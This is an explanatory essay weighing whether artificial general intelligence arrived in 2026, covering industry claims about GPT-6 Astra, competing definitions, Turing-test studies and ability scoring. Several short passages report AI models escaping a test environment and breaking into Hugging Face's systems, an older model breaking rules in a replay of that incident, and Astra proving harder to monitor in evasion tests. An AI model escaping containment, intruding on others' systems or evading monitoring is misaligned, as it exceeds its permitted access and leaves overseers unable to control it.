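# Has artificial general intelligence already arrived, and what would that mean for AI safety research?

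## The claim that AGI has arrived, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Researchers have used the term since the late 1990s, nearly always for something that did not exist yet, and several companies have made building it their stated goal. Researchers and companies never agreed on which abilities count, how well a system has to perform, or which humans it has to match. This vagueness mattered little while every system clearly fell short. In 2026, though, prominent people in the industry began to say that AGI exists, while others said that the same systems are not AGI.

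### The statements of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. His longer remarks were more tentative than the slogan. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch, he said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it hadn't happened that way. He thought most people's threshold for AGI lay somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the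 next one.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had trained it on. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that an earlier post, which Huang deleted, had put the number at 300,000. Huang had already announced AGI's arrival once earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

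OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed the term only days earlier. In a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September, he called AGI very poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Altman also said a declaration of AGI would have no significance, but that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. He and Brockman therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both think current models have reached roughly what people used to mean by AGI, and neither believes there is a sharp line, but they differ over whether the term is worth using.

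Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or standard of evidence for checking the claim, according to the AGI Society, a scholarly association with its own conference and journal. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) adds that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, a problem older than the current models. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, told Huang much the same more sharply, calling the post a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

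Both men also have money at stake. Huang sells the chips, and Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI in order to keep raising funds. A commercial motive does not make a claim false, but it does make a bare announcement from either of them weak evidence, so anyone judging the claim has to look directly at the systems and the definitions.

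### Where the term came from

The ambition to build AGI is much older than the term. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By the early 1970s it was obvious that the field had badly underestimated the problem, and funders began to press for useful applications. A second wave of optimism collapsed in the late 1980s. After that, many researchers avoided talking about human-level AI, and the field rebuilt its reputation on separate, manageable problems such as speech recognition and product recommendation. Systems of this kind are called narrow AI, meaning that they can do only the tasks they were built for. For example, a chess program can play chess better than any human but cannot draft a letter.

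Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 when discussing the implications of fully automated military production and operations. Around 2002, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel revived and popularized it. The term was taken up by a small community that wanted the field to return to its original aim. Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that anyone who talked about building thinking machines at the time was considered "a nutcase". The emphasis was on "general". Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point", and he and the other pioneers fully expected machines to surpass it.

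The meaning of "AGI" has drifted since then. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains to Musser that many people now use the term to mean something far above human ability, or to mean consciousness. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The earliest large chatbots were already general, though barely articulate, because a user could ask them to do almost anything.

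Whether AGI has arrived depends on which sense of the term is used. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, following the older emphasis on breadth, said in a 2023 essay that it already had. Someone using the newer sense can look at a much stronger system three years later and conclude that it still falls short.

### The vocabulary

A *language model* is a program that developers train to predict the next word in a text. Doing this well takes grammar and considerable knowledge about the world. Developers then train the model further, rewarding it for good answers and completed tasks. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. In September 2026, frontier models included Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic makes.

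On its own, a model only turns input into output. The software that gives it memory, tools and instructions is the *harness*, and the model and harness together are the *system*. The harness can greatly affect performance. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on one puzzle test with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. The distinction also affects what a verdict of "AGI" would apply to. In the Stratechery interview, the questioner suggested that AGI might require *continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training, as people improve on a job. Current systems partly achieve this by writing notes to themselves and reading them later. Brockman replied that whether memories are inside the model or in a file of notes is a detail, and that the notes had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. He was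 judging the system, so his answer would not satisfy a critic who wants the model itself to learn.

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. Much of the excitement about Astra concerned its ability to act as an agent. In OpenAI's video demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman thinks the ability to operate an ordinary computer could count as the start of the AGI era, though he also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces. Axios's launch coverage was more reserved and said it remained to be seen how well Astra would do such work outside demonstrations without critical errors.

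A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this debate. Two Stanford doctoral researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noticed that OpenAI had changed several of Astra's published figures around the launch. They blamed "benchmaxxing", which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* defines as running a test repeatedly with slightly different prompts, harnesses or amounts of computing power to get the highest score. That score reflects the system's best performance under laboratory conditions, and buyers will often get worse results.

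*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Its practical importance became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Safety research* is the wider field, which also includes methods for monitoring and containing systems that may not be aligned, and tests for dangerous abilities. Developers tie some of those tests to a *capability threshold*, a stated level of a specific dangerous ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

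OpenAI's findings about Astra show why the field needs all of these parts. In an OpenAI scenario modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke its rules nearly half the time and Astra never did, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which makes its good behaviour somewhat less certain. Both findings come from OpenAI, Astra's developer.

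*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many people expect it to come through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which are then better at that research. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that AI systems already write code, run experiments and analyse results for their developers, but none has yet developed its successor without human involvement.

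By November 2026 some of the public argument had moved from AGI to superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". On 22 November Elon Musk announced that it had arrived, two days after an Anthropic researcher said that he and the AI Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and presented no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, replied within hours that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions. The exchange repeated September's, with superintelligence in place of AGI. Musk had a mathematical feat in mind and LeCun was thinking of driving, a physical skill that teenagers learn in about twenty hours, but neither said how much of each kind of ability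 superintelligence requires.

### Who says what

Besides Brockman and Huang, several people and organisations say that AGI is here. Agüera y Arcas dates its arrival to the first large language models. A group of academics argued in the journal *Nature* in 2026 that current systems qualify. The consultancy Forrester agrees, with a reservation, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

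Marcus says Astra falls short by conventional definitions. Walsh is sceptical that it has matched all human cognitive abilities. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, does not think today's machines deserve to be called "general", and Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and also finds it lacking. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle test produced Astra's most celebrated score, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

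Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not clearly belong to either side. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to support the judgement.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

Johnson's position separates two issues that most of the other positions combine. The first is what present systems can do, a factual question that experiments can help answer even though benchmarks are imperfect. If Marcus and Brockman disagreed about whether Astra can run a company's accounts for a month without a serious mistake, someone could have it run the accounts for a month and check the results.

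No experiment can settle what "AGI" means. OpenAI alone has used at least two definitions. Its charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and elsewhere the company has described systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age, Johnson objects to both definitions for reasons unrelated to Astra's abilities. She says the charter's definition makes economic value the measure of intelligence, and that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She asks of the second definition which humans it refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and with which tools. Two people who agreed on every published test result could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived if they answered those questions differently.

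Deciding whether AGI has arrived does not settle how safety researchers should divide their effort between existing systems and the transition to superintelligence, unless some further premise links the term to a danger or a deadline. On the day Huang announced that AGI had arrived, he promised 400,000 more chips, while Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes how differently the supplier and the laboratory interpreted the same model. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman calls the term irrelevant but still expects his company's pace to depend on alignment and safety from now on.

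Some of the people most worried about the next few years hardly need the term "AGI". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reviews a round of revised forecasts in November 2026. He complains that people mean different things by AI timelines, and he states his own expectations in terms of specific abilities. He sees a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027. Someone who accepts that estimate has grounds to reconsider what safety researchers should be doing next year, whether or not Astra already counts as AGI.

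## AGI as broad competence: the argument that it is already here

The claim that AGI exists is most plausible in the older sense of the term, which emphasises breadth. Its most careful defence is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* that February by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They concluded that the language models of the time already had general intelligence. Astra came out seven months later and is stronger, so if the argument worked for those models, it works for Astra too.

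Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on a philosophy news site, set out the reasoning. Reduced to its premises, it goes like this:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of abilities across many domains, with sufficient depth in each. It does not require perfection, universality, human likeness or superintelligence.
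3. People attribute general intelligence to one another by inferring it from behaviour, and the same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. Current language models provide evidence of this kind that is at least as strong as the evidence people accept from each other.
5. Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

### What the premises require

The paper assumes its first premise without defending it. It acknowledges that some people think general intelligence does not exist even in humans, but sets this view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The view has at least one prominent supporter in the field, Yann LeCun. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that he rejects the whole idea, and that Hassabis replied by distinguishing general from universal intelligence. If LeCun is right, AGI has not arrived and never could,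 and the term would be useless for measuring progress.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Breadth means ability in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth means doing well in them, with more than superficial ability. The paper acknowledges that there is no sharp line for how much is sufficient. It relies on clear cases: humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not.

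The *Nature* comment rejects four requirements for general intelligence, three of them for the same reason. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism, nobody can do every cognitive task, and no human is superintelligent. If general intelligence required any of these, humans would lack it, which contradicts the first premise. This reasoning does not work against the fourth requirement, human likeness, because every human meets it. The comment instead argues that the human brain is only one possible design for a mind, and supports this with imagined cases such as an intelligent alien. Much of the criticism of the comment concerns this fourth requirement.

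What the authors are trying to establish also shifts somewhat. Daniel Story points out in the Daily Nous discussion that they start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. That definition already takes humans as the measure, yet the authors later dismiss some demands as biased towards humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system could have fairly general intelligence and still lack important human abilities. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition, says in Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) that cognitive scientists consider intelligence much broader than solving tasks. The abilities the institute lists include learning quickly from other people and working out how tasks fit together,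 neither of which is a subject like mathematics or language.

For the fourth premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that frontier models have reached the first two tiers and that the third is irrelevant, since hardly any humans reach it. They are not much troubled that models are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, because they never required universality.

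### Earlier appeals to generality

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reached the same verdict in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker. Their essay in the magazine *Noema*, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared ChatGPT and its rivals to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was already general, although later computers are far faster and more reliable.

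The essay identifies five kinds of generality: in topics, tasks, languages, modalities (text, images, sound) and what it calls instructability. Instructability matters most to the argument because it lets a user describe a new task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and have the model attempt it. A system built for a hundred planned tasks would still be narrow by comparison. The essay treats this difference as a discontinuity, but it also says that general intelligence should be measured on a scorecard with many dimensions rather than judged yes or no, which fits poorly with its confident title.

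The 2023 essay differs from the *Nature* argument mainly on depth, because it asked only for competence across a very wide range. It admits that models invented court cases, made simple arithmetic mistakes and were not qualified to practise law or medicine, although they could pass the exams. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) placed the essay in a long history of premature announcements. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted a podcast episode to it, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023). They criticised the claim as full of hype and moving goalposts, although it is usually defenders of AGI who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts.

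Robin Sloan, a novelist and programmer, argues even more simply in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026) that people should read the word "general" plainly. He contrasts every earlier landmark in AI, which did the one thing its makers trained it for, with large language models, which do almost anything. He dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3 beat specialised models at a wide range of language tasks. He is sure that if those researchers had seen the models of 2026 then, they would have called them AGI immediately.

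Sloan is probably right about how they would have reacted. But a first reaction to a demonstration is a poor guide to what a system can do over a month of work, and he grants that much of the physical world is still closed to these models and that they fail at some puzzles a person can solve in minutes. He proposes a rule, "Robin's Razor", under which anyone who is distinguishing kinds of generality is already looking at AGI. This rule sets no minimum depth, so it admits GPT-3, which nobody would have put in the expert tier of the *Nature* argument. Sloan is also open about having a tactical motive. He wants everyone to agree that AGI is here so that companies can no longer raise money by promising that it is coming soon.

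### The Turing test

The lowest tier of evidence takes its name from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed an "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and each witness tries to pass as the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing thought people would then have no grounds for calling the human intelligent but not the machine. He wanted the questions to cover almost any field of human activity, but left many details open, including how expert the interrogators should be.

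Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party version with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from an online recruitment site. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen of the *Nature* comment.) Interrogators talked to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words.

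The table gives each system's win rate over 1,023 games, meaning how often the interrogator chose it over the real human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
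| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Any machine could pass if interrogators chose at random, but these interrogators usually spotted ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed with the persona, but without it neither passed among the undergraduates.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This is in one way stranger than a rate of 50%, because it means they noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the people but misread it. An interrogator who knew this and always voted against their first impression would have found the human in nearly three out of four games. GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from people, but its result is still impressive because it matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than actual people did.

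Most interrogators did not ask the sort of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness to be human because the witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. But they doubt that tricks alone explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in each game it won.

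*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a later experiment that supports the same conclusion. The test was in Finnish, a language and culture in which the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model met the researchers' preregistered criterion. However, with so few games, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine.

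Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, criticize the *Nature* argument partly by questioning the Turing test. They cite Eugene Goostman, an older chatbot that reportedly passed a version of the test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. This criticism of the test is fair, but it weakens the argument only a little, because conversation is just the lowest tier of evidence and the olympiad medals don't depend on the Turing test.

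### What language models are said to lack

Other critics accept much of the evidence but say something essential is missing. The best-known version of this objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it and must therefore fail on truly new problems. The claim that they must fail on such problems is a prediction, so evidence can count against it.

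By early 2026, language models had solved several problems left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a contributor quotes a paper on these results as saying that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems, and that some of the solutions turned out to be in the literature already. The results refute the claim that models must fail on anything new, but they show little originality. If mathematicians confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher credited to himself and Claude, it will be much harder to describe the work as parroting.

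Other contributors to the same discussion say that models can interpolate between the examples they have seen but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One reply is that nobody knows how to apply this distinction to a system trained on a large part of the internet, because inputs have so many dimensions that almost every new one lies outside the known examples in some respect. Another contributor, who believes that models only interpolate, grants that most human work, including most of science, is interpolation too, so the limit would seldom matter.

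A second complaint is that language models have no *world model*, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Chen and colleagues reply that this requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan objects at Daily Nous that this ignores John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect answers in Chinese by following written rules. The man can answer the "what if" questions without understanding them. Chen and colleagues' reply in effect defines a world model by its outputs, so it will persuade only people who already accept the third premise.

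It does at least make the matter testable, but here too the results conflict. One contributor to Leiter Reports cites research for and against the view that language models form systematic models of the world. Another reports that models in early 2026 could draw a decent possum but labeled its foot "ear". A computer-vision specialist replies that this is probably an engineering fault, because developers had added vision to models that already worked with text, and expects a fix within one to three years. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, gives an example that better vision would not fix. He says language models decide legal cases more like students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions, which leave out the reasons that often settle an appeal.

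The authors answer the objection that intelligence requires a body by saying that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his being able to move. Will Conner, at Daily Nous, finds this beside the point. Researchers who think embodiment matters mostly care about feedback, which a creature gets by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Hawking had such feedback all his life. The reply therefore refutes the idea that intelligence needs muscles, but not the idea that it needs an environment. Current AI agents get some feedback, for instance when they run code and read the error messages, but nearly all of it comes from software.

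Chen and colleagues concede more about agency, accepting that language models do not form independent goals and usually act only when a user starts a task. They compare the models to the oracle at Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Conner responds that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that Chen and colleagues assert the opposite with hardly any argument. He has a point, although he also asserts his own requirement. The oracle comparison is also a poor fit for the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. And if Chen and colleagues are right that intelligence does not require autonomy, we learn little about how dangerous a system is from knowing that it is AGI in their sense, since it could be very capable and still do nothing unless asked.

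The weakest of the replies concerns *hallucination*, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently. The reply is that humans also have false memories and biases, and that hallucination is becoming less common. This shows that error is compatible with intelligence, which few critics deny. A commenter at Daily Nous makes a stronger objection, that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer firmly anyway.

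### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

That experiment also bears on the third premise, because two kinds of judge reached the same answers in different ways. Chen and colleagues say that we decide whether other people understand by accumulating evidence from what they do, without looking inside their heads. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, because we infer that people understand when that best explains what they say and do.

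Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects with an old counterexample, an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would behave perfectly without being intelligent at all. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin says this is irrelevant to the conceptual point, and he is right that behaviour cannot *guarantee* intelligence. The paper he is criticising never claimed that it could, only that no single test is definitive. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

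Maudlin's second argument is better. He says the same performance is stronger evidence from one source than from another. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that something is a piece of fruit. If you learned that many people had spent years making convincing fake fruit, and that the store might stock it, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, when we judge a speaker's intelligence by what they say, it matters that they have a human brain and no phone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject any requirement that a system be built in a particular way, because they think a good test should be sufficient by itself. Maudlin can accept that AI need not resemble a brain, since his argument is about how strong the evidence is.

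Passing an exam can be much weaker evidence of understanding when the test-taker could pass by memorisation. Suppose that 90% of people who understand the law pass a certain exam, and 1% of people who don't. Someone who understands the law is then 90 times as likely to pass as someone who doesn't. Now suppose that a system which has memorised thousands of past papers would pass 90% of the time if it understood the law, and half the time if it didn't. Understanding would then make the system less than twice as likely to pass.

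Mitchell makes this point about real tests in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Exams for humans are designed for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet. She notes that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. She also describes a program that seemed to recognise skin cancer but was partly relying on the rulers that doctors had placed beside malignant lesions. These are old systems, and they don't show that Astra lacks the abilities its results suggest. But they illustrate why exam results are not enough to support premise 4, which also needs tests using problems that could not have been in the training data and variations that a system relying on the wrong cues would fail.

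*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) goes further and calls the inference circular. Salvaggio argues that engineers optimise a language model to produce the outward signs of thought, and the *Nature* authors then treat those signs as evidence of thought. This objection is serious for conversation, where developers reward something close to sounding thoughtful. It is weaker for work that can be judged by something other than a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

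In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people infer intelligence in one another because they have no other explanation for what humans do. For language models, he says, the statistical prediction of text is a sufficient explanation. He would accept that a system is AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour, so no amount of working code would persuade him.

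This standard seems too strict. If neuroscientists explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Vannacci could answer that humans qualify automatically because the concept comes from them, but then the standard applies only to machines, and any machine that engineers fully understood would fail it. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict text also does not settle what the model learned to do in order to predict it. Leon Bergen says he and his colleagues in the field do not understand why they succeeded. Some researchers have begun to investigate, and a contributor to Leiter Reports points to studies of circuits inside language models that pick up and continue new patterns in a prompt, which would be hard to explain as interpolation between remembered examples.

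## AGI as a match for human abilities across the board

Chen and colleagues required sufficient depth in many domains but did not specify how much was sufficient. Under a stricter definition, a system must match people on every ability, so a single missing ability can disqualify it however well it does elsewhere. To apply this definition, someone has to choose the abilities, the people to compare with, and a rule for combining the results into one verdict.

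In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris sorted AI systems by how general they are and how well they perform compared with people. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the top 10%, a "Virtuoso" one the top 1%, and a "Superhuman" one beats everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with adults who can write English. The researchers classed the chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT, as Emerging AGI, and put no general system at the Competent level.

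A general system qualifies for a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, so it can still be weak at some. But the grid has no fixed list of tasks, so two people could put the same system on different levels. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes the best-known later score as an attempt to replace this vague "wide range" of tasks with a definite list.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

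That score comes from *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). Its more than thirty authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The definition leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions.

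Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many tests to many people and looking at which scores rise and fall together, because those tests presumably draw on a shared ability. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The researchers adapted ten of the broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total, so the table shows points out of ten.

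| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
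| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

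A third of the improvement came from sight and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored 0. The most striking result is that GPT-5, like GPT-4, scored 0 in long-term memory storage. This ability includes recalling the name of a person met the day before, or formatting a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Developers freeze a model's internal settings after training, so GPT-5 retained nothing from one session to the next.

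The score is less precise than it looks. People grade a system by hand against a large collection of task descriptions with examples, using whatever tests are best at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. Their standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" implies, since 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many educated people can't keep a beat or do calculus.

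No score for a 2026 model appears to have been published. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to Astra's. Forrester complains that Marcus helped write this definition but now judges AGI by ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus could have rejected Huang's announcement using the easier definition, because nobody has shown that Astra scores 100% on it.

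The best substitute for a new score is *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which examined what GPT-5 still lacked and how big an advance each gap would take to close. Khoja and Hiscott, the first of whom also co-wrote the definition, thought ordinary engineering would close nearly all the gaps. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 later scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Progress was slower in intuitive physics, where the best models did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically plausible.

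Khoja and Hiscott also found that several of the gaps probably reflected the same weakness. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, so much of their apparent weakness in reasoning was a weakness in vision. The score counts poor vision repeatedly, under visual processing, reasoning, working memory and speed. A system that learned to see properly would gain points in all four at once, so the total could jump even though a percentage gives the impression of steady progress.

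They made an exception for long-term memory storage, which they expected to need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, though not as deep a change as the design that underlies all current language models. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he said the newest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

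### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of ten ability scores can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0 on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. If the bar for AGI is 90%, the system passes using the arithmetic mean but gets the lowest possible score using the geometric mean.

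Both rules belong to a family called generalised means. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, however high the others are. The next table keeps nine abilities at 100% and varies the tenth.

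| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The arithmetic mean falls only slightly when an ability is missing. The geometric mean is too sensitive, rising from 0 to 63% when the missing ability improves from zero to just above zero. Once the weak ability reaches half the human level, the three rules give nearly the same score.

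All of these averaging rules give a score of 100% only to a system with full marks in every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for that score, so their own verdict does not depend on the choice of rule. But the claim that GPT-5 was about halfway to AGI does depend on it, as does any threshold below 100%. A system could reach Khoja's 95% threshold with half the human level of long-term memory.

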